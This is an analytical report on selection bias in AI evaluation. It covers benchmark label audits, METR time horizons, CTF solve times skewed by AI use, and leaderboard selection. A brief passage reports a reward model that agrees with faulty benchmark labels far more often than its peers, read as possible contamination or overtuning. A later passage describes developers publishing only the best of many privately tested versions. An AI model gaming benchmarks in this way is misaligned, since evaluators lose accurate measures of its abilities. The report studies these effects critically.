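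A wrong answer key can give similar evidence, because a model that reasons well should usually disagree with it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical method to find probable labelling errors in tests of reward models, which rate other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with the faulty labels 78% of the time, while comparable models did so 38% of the time. Land considers this consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

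### What an audit of failures misses

Most of these audits began with questions that a model had failed. Faulty questions are concentrated among failures, so this is an efficient way to find them. But it also filters questions by outcome, which biases the audit's own conclusions.

Auditors who check only a model's failures can't find the tests that let wrong solutions pass. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 coding tasks. Of its 200 failures, 100 were correct solutions that bad tests rejected. Of its 800 passes, 60 were incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. The model solved 840 tasks, so its score should be 84%. An auditor who looks only at failures will count the 100 rejected solutions as passes and raise the score from 80% to 90%, which is further from 84% than the original score was.

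Weak tests are a problem in these benchmarks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, a paper on auditing tests of rule-based decisions, cites a tool called UTBoost that adds tests to SWE-bench tasks and has exposed incorrect solutions that the original tests accepted. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-based review did so in 4.1%. OpenAI could find these tasks because its automatic filter was not limited to failed attempts. None of the main kinds of fault it reported for SWE-bench Verified would let incorrect solutions pass.

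Guo measured how much a one-sided correction can inflate a score. On the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, the best model scored 62.5% with the original labels. The score rose by 8 points when Guo accepted either the original label or any class that the relabellers had found in the photograph. This method can correct answers that were wrongly marked as errors, but not answers that were wrongly marked as correct. Guo then accepted only the classes that were really in the photograph, and left out photographs that contained no ImageNet class. On the remaining photographs, the score rose by only 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance. Of the answers originally marked wrong, 26% were now right, but 13% of those originally marked right were now wrong because they had matched wrong labels.

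Checking only failures also gives only a lower bound on the faults in a whole benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified the bound is 16.4%, because nobody in the 2026 audit reviewed the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those tasks consistently, so few are likely to have tests that reject all correct work, but any number could have tests that are too weak. Applying the 59.4% fault rate among the audited tasks to all 500 would also be wrong, since OpenAI had picked out the ones most likely to be faulty. Checking randomly chosen tasks would avoid both problems.

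An audit can also favour the model whose failures it starts from. For the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues again reviewed only those that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier set of runs, and they excluded the ones they found to be flawed. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Those percentages correspond to about 96 correct answers before the audit and about 91 after, so the score rose because the set contained far fewer of the questions Sol failed, not because Sol solved more.

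If the excluded questions were flawed, removing them was right, and 78.7% is the better estimate of how Sol does on sound ones. But the audit would have kept any flawed question that Sol answered "correctly", including any that only other models failed. Before the audit, Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost level, at 47.3% and 47.0%. Afterwards, Sol led by 78.7% to 75.7%. This looks like the own-vote penalty in reverse, but three points on 116 questions is three or four questions, so the wider lead could easily be chance.

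The same researchers' work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in the theory of solids and liquids, is less open to this objection. They repaired 29 problems, excluded only one, and used the same grading method before and after. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and excluding one problem could account for very little of that increase. Someone could still object that clarifying a problem makes it easier, though the physicists tried to add only the assumptions needed to determine the answer.

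Zhai and colleagues' audit of Humanity's Last Exam covered every question, but it used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions to certify. A question that several strong models all failed could go back to the experts for another review. Suppose 100 questions are all sound and the models solve 40. Reviewers accept those 40, examine the other 60 more closely, and set 20 of them aside as uncertain. The models then score 50% on the 80 certified questions instead of 40%, although no question was faulty.

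Zhai and colleagues took some care to avoid this. Experts made the final decisions, and agreement among models did not count as proof that an answer was right. But models also suggested repairs, after reading earlier models' answers to the same question. If an expert adopted a mistaken suggestion, models that made the same mistake would be marked correct under the new key. Some of the 30 to 40 points that models gained on the corrected questions could have come from this, and it's impossible to tell how much from the scores alone. One way to check would be to have experts repair a sample of the questions without seeing any model's answer.

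## How does counting only successful human attempts change AI time horizons?

Counting only successful human attempts probably makes AI time horizons too short. METR rates a task's length by how long successful human attempts took. This leaves out slow people who gave up, so a task can look shorter than it is, which shortens the horizons of the models that complete it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but hardly changes how fast they grow.

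### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later title of the paper that introduced the time horizon. It has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. Most tasks have a target score, and an attempt that misses it is a failure.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For three times, this means multiplying them and taking the cube root, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.
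3. Each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to these success rates, using the logarithm of the task's length, and reads off the time horizon at 50%.

The curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β.

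Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 27, so METR would rate the task at 3 hours. A model with a 3-hour horizon and a β of 1 should complete the task half the time. The model should succeed on 80% of attempts at a 45-minute task, 67% at a 90-minute task and 33% at a 6-hour task.

### Half of the human attempts drop out

The original study had two kinds of human data. On the shortest tasks, which take up to 30 seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks, which range from one minute to 30 hours, only 286 of 558 succeeded. The 272 failed attempts, almost half of that group, had no effect on the recorded times.

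Kwa and colleagues held people and models to the same target scores on most of the longer tasks. A model's failures lower its success rate and shorten its time horizon, but a person's failed attempts drop out of the calculation. Whether a human attempt counts therefore depends on its result, as in the invented trial where people without AI abandoned every hard task.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the failures. METR wants to know how long a task takes someone who can do it, and an attempt by someone without the necessary knowledge provides little evidence of that. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If failure is unrelated to speed, the times from successful attempts are a fair sample.

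Some people presumably fail because they are slow and run out of patience or time. Kwa accepts that measured task lengths would increase if METR treated a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted. The models' time horizons would then increase too.

### A task that two people abandoned

Survival analysis can include censored times, such as those of abandoned attempts. Suppose five people attempted the task in the earlier example. Three finished, after 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and two gave up, after 4 and 6 hours. The success-only rule still gives a task length of 3 hours.

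The most common survival estimate, the Kaplan–Meier method, goes through the finishing times in order and tracks the share of people who would still be working:

- At 2 hours, one of five people finishes, so 80% remain.
- At 3 hours, one of the remaining four finishes, so the share falls to 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- At 4 hours, one person gives up, which leaves two people working. The share stays at 60%, because nobody has finished.
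- At 4.5 hours, one of those two finishes, so the share falls to 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The estimate first drops below half at 4.5 hours, so this is the median time for the task. The median of the three successful times is 3 hours, the same as their geometric mean. Including the two abandoned attempts therefore raises the estimated task length by 50%.

This method assumes that people who give up would have needed about as long, on average, as others who were still working at that point. The assumption fails if they quit because of the task's difficulty. Suppose the two people had given up after one hour because they could see they would need ten. The true median of the five times is still 4.5 hours, but the survival estimate is now 3 hours, the same as when counting successes alone. This is because both people left before anyone finished, and the method excludes them from then on.

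Pay can bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the two who left after an hour were the fastest workers, who would have finished in 90 minutes but left for better-paid work. The true median is then 2 hours, but the survival estimate is still 3 hours. Without knowing why they left, we can say only that the median is between 2 and 4.5 hours.

Many failures also may not be censored completion times. Someone who submits a wrong solution after three hours might have fixed it in a fourth, or might never have found the mistake, in which case there is no completion time to estimate.

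ErnestScribbler's figure of 28–47% is therefore best read as an estimate of the effect under one set of assumptions about why people failed. The effect is small compared with the uncertainty in any single horizon. For example, Kwa's note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### Why the trend moves less than the level

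The formula uses only the ratio *t*/*h*, so if every task were 50% longer, every model's horizon would be 50% longer too. The ratios between models' horizons would stay the same, so the time it takes horizons to double wouldn't change. Kwa and colleagues estimated this doubling time at 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025.

An error that grows with task length changes the trend, and the effect is larger when the trend covers fewer doublings. In the original data, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is about twelve doublings. If the shortest tasks have the right lengths but the longest should be twice as long, the true rise would be thirteen doublings in the same time, making the doubling time about 8% shorter. Over a rise from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, the same error would make the doubling time 20% shorter.

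In ErnestScribbler's analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa argues that the long-run trend holds because the tasks' lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But he also reports a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

ErnestScribbler points to another bias, which can't be tested with the public data. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the measured human times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks. This would lower the estimated horizons of the best models more than those of weaker ones, making growth look slower than it was.

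Time horizons can depend much more on who is timed than on how failed attempts are treated. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. METR's horizons are therefore a fair guide to how models compare with a newly hired freelancer, but they greatly overstate the length of the tasks that models can take over from someone who already knows the project.

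### Did models overtake people in 2025?

One can also fit METR's curve to people's success rates instead of a model's. By this measure, the professionals in Kwa and colleagues' study had a time horizon of about 90 minutes, less than o3's 110 minutes. Taken literally, this would mean that o3, released in April 2025, was already more reliable than skilled professionals on 90-minute tasks.

METR sets this figure aside because it didn't give people enough incentive to keep working on tasks they found hard. It asked them to finish as quickly as possible so that it could time the successes. The success rate may be low because people gave up on tasks they could have finished.

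Critics of METR's approach argued in early 2026 that human reliability is a fairer standard than a fixed 50% success rate. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so it seemed arbitrary to the critics to require 50% from a model at a length where few people reach it. They proposed defining a model's horizon as the longest task length at which it succeeds more often than people do. On METR's graph, this is where the model's curve crosses the human one.

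This definition is problematic because the crossing point depends heavily on the slope of the human curve, which poor incentives distort. Suppose people have a horizon of 1.5 hours, and a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6.

| β for people | Where the two curves cross |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 28 hours |
| 0.50 | 540 hours |
| 0.55 | 194,000 hours |
| 0.60 | They never cross |

In the second row, people and the model would both succeed about 5% of the time at the crossing point, on a task far longer than any in METR's suite. A slightly different pay scheme could move that crossing point from a few days' work to a lifetime's. Comparing the model with people does require human success rates, as the critics say, but these data can't provide reliable ones for long tasks.

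### Long tasks that nobody has timed

Because METR counts only successful attempts, a task that nobody completes has no usable human time, and METR needs an estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that experts set the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026, because METR had no valid human times or too few of them.

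The gap is largest for long tasks. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed the same suite. In a comment there, a statistician who works with METR wrote that "something like only" 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human times. The horizons of the best models depend mainly on these long tasks.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry measured how noisy the task lengths are. About 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest ratings are therefore likely to include many that are actually shorter than rated. This is regression to the mean again, and it makes the best models' horizons too long, whereas dropping human failures has the opposite effect.

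Barry estimated this effect by adding more noise to the lengths, seeing how much the horizons rose, and projecting backwards to no noise at all. He also tried other changes to the analysis:

| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon | Effect on their 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Falls by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | Rises by about 20%, but anything from 0% to 50% is possible |
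| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% | Changes less |
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% | Rises by up to 100% |
| Use only the tasks METR keeps private | Changes little for most models, but falls by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Falls for most recent models |

Barry did not account for failed human attempts, and he lists doing so among the changes he had no room to try. Raising a horizon by 28–47% and then lowering it by 30% gives roughly 90–103% of the original. The two corrections might therefore nearly cancel for a leading model, although both are uncertain and nobody has applied them together.

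The two corrections would not cancel out in the trend. Noise in task lengths had little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower only the most recent points on the graph and make recent growth look slower. Accounting for failed human attempts raises old and new horizons by similar proportions.

Fitting a logistic curve can also shorten a model's horizon when its results improve. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under a steep logistic curve, a strong model would almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Some of those failures may come from faulty tasks, which could therefore lengthen a strong model's horizon.

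Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. It can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

### What a longer horizon means

A time horizon also depends on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating every task's difficulty from the results of 26 models, then fitting a relationship between difficulty and human time that didn't have to be a straight line. It was close to straight for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for models than a 2-minute one.

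A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The correction matters most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The strongest models' curves hardly change. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially but warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

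Moss reached a similar view of the trend using a different method. With the newer suite, horizons doubled about every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). But steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fitted the data equally well. The average forecast for when models would reach a one-month horizon was September 2028 under steady growth and November 2027 under one accelerating curve. Like METR, Moss treated the human times as exact and cautioned that this makes the intervals too narrow.

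### Choosing tasks by what models can do

METR also selects on model performance when it writes its tasks. Kwa acknowledges in the note that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, and that this could cause selection bias even though METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models.

This probably makes horizons too short, because among tasks that take people four hours, those that current models fail are likely to be unusually hard for AI. It could also make the trend too steep, because it shortens horizons more for the models METR had in mind when it wrote the tasks than for later models with different weaknesses, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Kwa doesn't estimate either effect.

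Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, measures what a stricter filter would do, though for a different quantity. Some analysts had used horizon curves to argue that a model's hazard, its risk of failing at each moment, declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that these curves can't show this, because long tasks differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard never declines within any one task.

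Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its runs at four-hour tasks. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, both will succeed only 25% of the time. Agreement between runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ, and Zhao uses it to estimate 1/*k*, which describes the shape of the hazard. The hazard is constant if 1/*k* equals 1, declining if it is higher, and rising if it is lower.

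Zhao then simulated models with a known hazard on the tasks in METR's public data. With all tasks, the average error in 1/*k* was between −0.021 and +0.010. Dropping the tasks that every model or no model solved raised it to between +0.149 and +0.322. The filter removes many of the tasks on which runs agree, so outcomes on the remaining tasks look more like coin flips. An error of that size would make a constant hazard look like a declining one.

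METR does not use this filter, and Zhao included it only for comparison. But it resembles the one in the SWE-bench re-analysis described earlier, which kept only problems that some but not all top entries had solved. The simulations examine the shape of the hazard, so they don't show how much such a filter would change a 50% horizon or its growth.

Selecting tasks by human results can also change Zhao's conclusions. With all the tasks in METR's newer data, the 95% interval for 1/*k* was entirely below 1 for nine of ten leading models, which suggests a rising hazard under Zhao's assumptions. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below 1. This may partly be because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the typical estimate across all the models Zhao could analyse also moved closer to 1, from 0.66 to 0.78.

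### Measuring the newest models

METR's suite has few tasks long enough to test the best current models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Above that length, a time horizon depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve and on a few tasks that hardly anyone has timed.

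Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If half of those attempts failed, as in the original study, and the failures were independent, about a quarter of the tasks would still have no time from a successful attempt.

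In METR's latest assessment, from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR has added more open-ended tasks and ones that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

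## What happens when the humans who set the standard are using AI?

When the people who set the standard use AI, tasks that AI can do are recorded as easy, so an AI system tested against that standard looks less capable than it is. The clearest case is capture-the-flag contests, where solve times have fallen and many teams now finish with full marks. AI is probably the main cause of the sharp changes in 2026, but the slower decline before then has several other plausible explanations.

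### Difficulty by stopwatch

METR has to pay people to be timed, but capture-the-flag contests record human times anyway. Hundreds or thousands of teams attempt the same challenges, and the organisers log when each team submits the hidden string, called a flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 challenges used in four contests between 2022 and 2024. It rates each challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

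This rating predicted the results of models from 2024 well. Without hints, none of the eight models solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the 40 challenges.

A first solve time is how long the fastest team took, so it depends on how many teams enter. If each team has a 1% chance of solving a challenge within an hour, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 teams and more than 99.9% with 1,000. The contests Zhang and colleagues used had between about 500 and 4,493 teams, so two challenges with the same first solve time may not be equally hard.

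For the same reason, a few AI users can change the rating. Suppose 500 teams enter a contest and five of them use an AI agent, a model that can run commands and solve problems on its own. The agent solves a challenge in ten minutes, while the other 495 teams need several hours. The first solve time is then ten minutes, even though the typical team is no faster than before.

### A horizon stuck below four hours

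Suppose a contest has 100 challenges that each take an unaided human four hours, and agents can solve 60 of them. An evaluator who had unaided human times would find that agents succeed on 60% of four-hour tasks, so the agents' 50% time horizon is more than four hours.

Now the teams start using agents. They solve those 60 challenges in ten minutes each, and the other 40 still take four hours. An evaluator who tests the same agents against the new times gets these results:

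| Recorded human time | Challenges | Solved by agents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 4 hours | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The agents now appear to solve every ten-minute task and no four-hour task, so their measured horizon is somewhere between the two. Better agents would get the same result. If they could solve 90 of the 100 challenges, teams would record 90 ten-minute times and 10 four-hour times, and the success rates would still be 100% and 0%. If they could solve all of them, the contest would have no long tasks to test them on.

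The recorded time is a post-treatment variable because it depends on whether an agent can solve the challenge. Sorting challenges by this time therefore separates the ones agents can solve from the ones they can't before the test starts.

A model that is better than the ones competitors used can still raise the measured horizon. Suppose a new model solves 80 of the challenges, including the original 60. It solves 20 of the 40 that still have four-hour times, so its measured horizon is four hours, even though it succeeds on 80% of the work that takes an unaided team four hours.

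The Cybench results look similar, with mostly successes up to 11 minutes and only failures above that. This pattern probably reflects real difficulty, because the models of 2024 were too weak to have produced the human times on the slower challenges. The same pattern in a 2026 contest would be ambiguous. Models might be failing at long tasks, or competitors might have used agents on every task that agents can do.

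### Eight years of falling times

The longest record comes from Hack The Box, a training site that releases deliberately insecure computers, called machines, for people to break into. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* examines 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. The time the fastest person took to gain full control of a machine fell by 16.5% a year, though release date explained only 12% of the variation. It also compares machines released before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

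| Difficulty tier | Median before | Median after | Change | Machines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 minutes | 29 minutes | −47% | 43 |
| Medium | 106 minutes | 73 minutes | −32% | 47 |
| Hard | 261 minutes | 191 minutes | −27% | 32 |
| Insane | 927 minutes | 303 minutes | −67% | 15 |

These figures don't show that language models made times fall faster. Times were already falling before ChatGPT, and the author attributes this to better conventional tools. A steady fall of 16.5% a year would cut times by about 54% over the roughly 4.3 years between the midpoints of the two periods. Times fell by less than that in three of the four tiers, and the fourth has only 15 machines in the later period. The author sees a steeper decline after 2022 in the plotted data, but the reported tests show only that the two periods differ.

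Two other possible causes are a growing number of competitors and the published solutions to older machines. The author argues that more competitors would speed up every tier about equally, whereas the actual fall in times grows with difficulty. But the table doesn't show that pattern, since Hard machines had the smallest fall and Easy ones the second largest. More competitors also wouldn't affect every tier equally, because the fastest time drops most where people's times vary most. The author accepts that the data show a correlation and can't establish how anyone solved a machine.

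Splitting the machines by tier compares like with like only if AI hasn't affected the tiers. According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), Hack The Box estimates the difficulty of its contest challenges from how long the median participant takes. If it rates machines in a similar way, AI can move a machine into an easier tier by helping people solve it faster.

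Suppose four machines take 30, 50, 100 and 200 minutes, and the site calls anything under an hour easy. The easy machines average 40 minutes and the hard ones 150. AI then halves each machine's time, to 15, 25, 50 and 100 minutes, which moves the third machine into the easy tier. The easy machines now average 30 minutes, and the one remaining hard machine takes 100. The tier averages fall by only 25% and 33%, although AI cut each machine's time by 50%.

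If the site's staff rate machines before release, competitors' times can't affect the rating directly. But staff who expect competitors to have AI might build harder machines for each tier, which would also hide some of AI's effect. Pooling all the machines removes the dependence on ratings but lets changes in the mix of machines affect the trend. The share rated Insane fell from 15% to 11% between the two periods, which would make the overall decline look slightly larger.

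### The company contest

Hack The Box also runs a yearly contest for companies' security teams. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the median solve came 26.1 hours after the start of the event in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. These times include the hours before a team opened the challenge, so if a team opens a challenge 25 hours into the event and solves it in 20 minutes, the recorded time is more than 25 hours.

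The median also leaves out unsolved challenges. If many more beginners enter, solve a few easy challenges on the first day and then stop, the median solve comes earlier without anyone working faster. Hack The Box acknowledges that the challenges, competitors, preparation and tools all changed between years, and that its data can't isolate a single cause.

The fall also fits poorly with the timing of the AI agents that competitors describe as a turning point in late 2025 and early 2026, since about 80% of it happened between 2024 and 2025. In 2026, accounts registered to AI agents submitted 4.2% of the flags, too few to move the median far, though people could also have used AI through their own accounts. The number of teams that solved everything fits that timing better, rising from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, when 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent account.

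### A sudden break in 2026

The change is much sharper in picoCTF, a contest run by Carnegie Mellon University that draws many students. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill or Shortcut?* that the median first solve time for hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Ordinary teams improved too, and the average share of the field that solved a hard challenge rose from between 5% and 7% to more than 18%. The top fifty teams solved every challenge and finished with the same score, so only speed separated them.

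Kearns and colleagues consider three other explanations:

- **Easier challenges.** They say that the difficulty of the challenges stayed stable, which is the organisers' own judgement.
- **Leaked answers.** Past leaks produced late bursts of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solves came as soon as the contest opened.
- **Stronger entrants.** They argue that a more talented field would have improved across the board, whereas returning competitors became less likely to improve their percentile. This argument is weak, because strong newcomers would push returning competitors down the rankings.

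AI still seems the most likely main cause. An eightfold fall in one year is hard to explain by gradual changes in conventional tools or in who enters, and the logs show some participants running automated agents. The platform can't measure how many others used AI.

Something similar happened at BSidesSF, a contest held in San Francisco and online in March 2026. In the official standings, CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026), 16 of 688 teams tied on the full 6,244 points. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a competitor recalls that only one team came close to solving everything in 2025. In 2026, at least 25 teams solved each challenge. The competitor writes that the challenges were not much easier than in 2025 and that the top ten teams had fully automated their work.

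That is one person's judgement, and different entrants could explain part of the change, especially as the contest had no limit on team size. The same competitor came fifth playing alone in 2025, and estimates they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. Almost half the players in the room in 2025 seemed to have ChatGPT open, so that contest isn't an unaided baseline either.

Testing AI on old challenges can rule out that the challenges became easier. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused challenges from an earlier study by RAND, a research organisation. In that study, novices and more technical participants had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, but almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026, Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour with little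 guidance. This shows that agents had improved enough to cause a sudden fall in solve times, though it doesn't measure how much faster skilled competitors became.

### Points, ratings and medals

AI also affects the scores that contests use to rank people. At BSidesSF, the points for a challenge fall as more teams solve it, including for teams that have already solved it. Suppose a challenge is worth 500 points when few teams solve it and 100 when more than 50 do. In a contest with ten such challenges, each solved by few teams, an agent that solves eight earns 4,000 of the 5,000 points, or 80%. If 60 teams then enter with the same agent, those eight challenges drop to 100 points each. The agent now earns 800 of 1,800 points, or 44%, for solving the same challenges.

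Falling point values also make it misleading to compare how quickly teams reach a given total. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that an agent called CAI reached 10,000 points in a 2025 contest more than 100 minutes before the eventual winner. Some challenges may have been worth less by the time the winner got there, so the winner may have had to solve more of them to reach the same total. CAI led only briefly and, according to Security Boulevard, finished sixth after a pause.

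Programming contests often use ratings based on the Elo system from chess, in which only the differences between ratings matter. A contestant rated *D* points below an opponent has a chance of finishing ahead of

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Suppose AI help is worth 200 rating points and everyone uses it except one person. That person's win rate against previously equal opponents falls from 50% to 24%, so their rating falls even though their skill hasn't changed. If all contestants used the same agent and added nothing of their own, the agent entered by itself would win half the time, and its rating would be average however capable it was.

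Developers often prefer to report a human percentile. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports one company's claim that its system beat more than 99% of human participants on six challenge sites. A percentile depends on who counts as a participant. When Petrov and Volkov ran an AI track at the Cyber Apocalypse contest in March 2025, the best agent came 859th. That placed it in about the top tenth of the 8,129 registered teams, but only about the top fifth of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge.

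An AI system's percentile can also change because the human contestants change. A system that scores higher than 900 of 1,000 contestants could have a different percentile against another group, even if its ability stays the same.

| Change in the field | AI's place | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101st of 1,001 | Top 10% |
| 100 stronger teams join with AI | 201st of 1,101 | Top 18% |
| 50 of the 100 best people leave | 51st of 951 | Top 5% |
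| 500 of the weakest people leave | 101st of 501 | Top 20% |

Medals that go to a fixed share of contestants have the same problem. If the top tenth of 1,000 people win gold, the cut-off is the 100th best score. If 60 people using AI join and beat everyone else, there are 106 gold medals, and 46 are left for the original contestants. An AI system now has to match the 46th best of the original contestants to reach gold. Evaluators could use an older contest and its cut-off, but a model may have seen the problems and solutions in training.

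The field seems to be changing in both directions. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an opinion post by a competitor whose team regularly placed in the top ten, says that many leading teams have stopped playing or now play with far fewer people. The post gives no counts, so it can't show how much this has shifted the rankings.

There is better evidence that top teams use AI. In 2026, RITSEC, a student-run contest, banned contestants from using AI to solve challenges. One organiser, sylvie (2026), reports in *ritsec 2026* that more than 100 of about 800 teams were disqualified for breaking this rule. Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's world ranking, 36 entered, and only 8 of those avoided disqualification. The organisers focused on the top of the scoreboard, so they probably missed AI users lower down. They also relied partly on judgement, though only one of about twenty appeals succeeded.

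Staff at two AI developers, Anthropic and Z.ai, appeared to run two of the disqualified teams. The Anthropic team was called jeanclaude, and a team of that name also came 25th at BSidesSF. So a developer comparing its model with the "human" standings could be comparing it partly with its own earlier entries.

### Separating people from AI

Some contests keep separate results for teams with and without AI. In the NeuroGrid contest of November 2025, 120 AI teams and 958 human teams attempted the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box found that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams. The strongest human team solved all 36, and the strongest AI team solved 32.

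Easier challenges can't explain these differences, because both groups faced the same ones. But teams chose which group to join, so those with AI may already have been more skilled or motivated. Hack The Box also found that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower, which it attributes to agents getting stuck, but they might also have been slower because they finished harder challenges, as in the invented trial where AI appeared to triple the time a task takes.

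Other contests offer a separate scoreboard for teams that use less AI, but these don't produce a fully unaided baseline. UMassCTF (2026) gave the same challenges to a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one. The Old Fashioned division banned autonomous agents but allowed chatbots for writing scripts and finding bugs, so its times could still be shorter than unaided ones. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they used little AI. Neither contest offered prizes on its low-AI scoreboard, which left little reason to cheat but also gave prize-seeking teams a reason to compete elsewhere. The remaining teams may be faster or slower than a typical team.

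NorthSec asked players to report their use of AI with each flag. These reports could separate aided from unaided solve times for every challenge, without making teams choose a division. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax points out that players don't have to tell the truth and that it is unclear what to report when AI helped only a little.

Running AI outside the contest keeps it from changing the human standings. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 17 new challenges while 95 people competed on them in person. The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. However, the researchers had given 41 of the competitors an AI assistant, so the ranking doesn't compare the agent with unaided people alone.

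Tang and colleagues also found that some challenges that were hard for people were easy for agents, and vice versa. The times people take without AI would therefore still be an imperfect guide to what is hard for AI, but AI's successes would no longer shorten them.

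## How do leaderboards select the results that people see?

A model reaches the top of a leaderboard partly through ability and partly through luck. Developers can increase the role of luck by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. On Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would add roughly 10 to 20 rating points. That can lift a model past several close competitors, but it is small compared with the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

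### How votes and tests become a ranking

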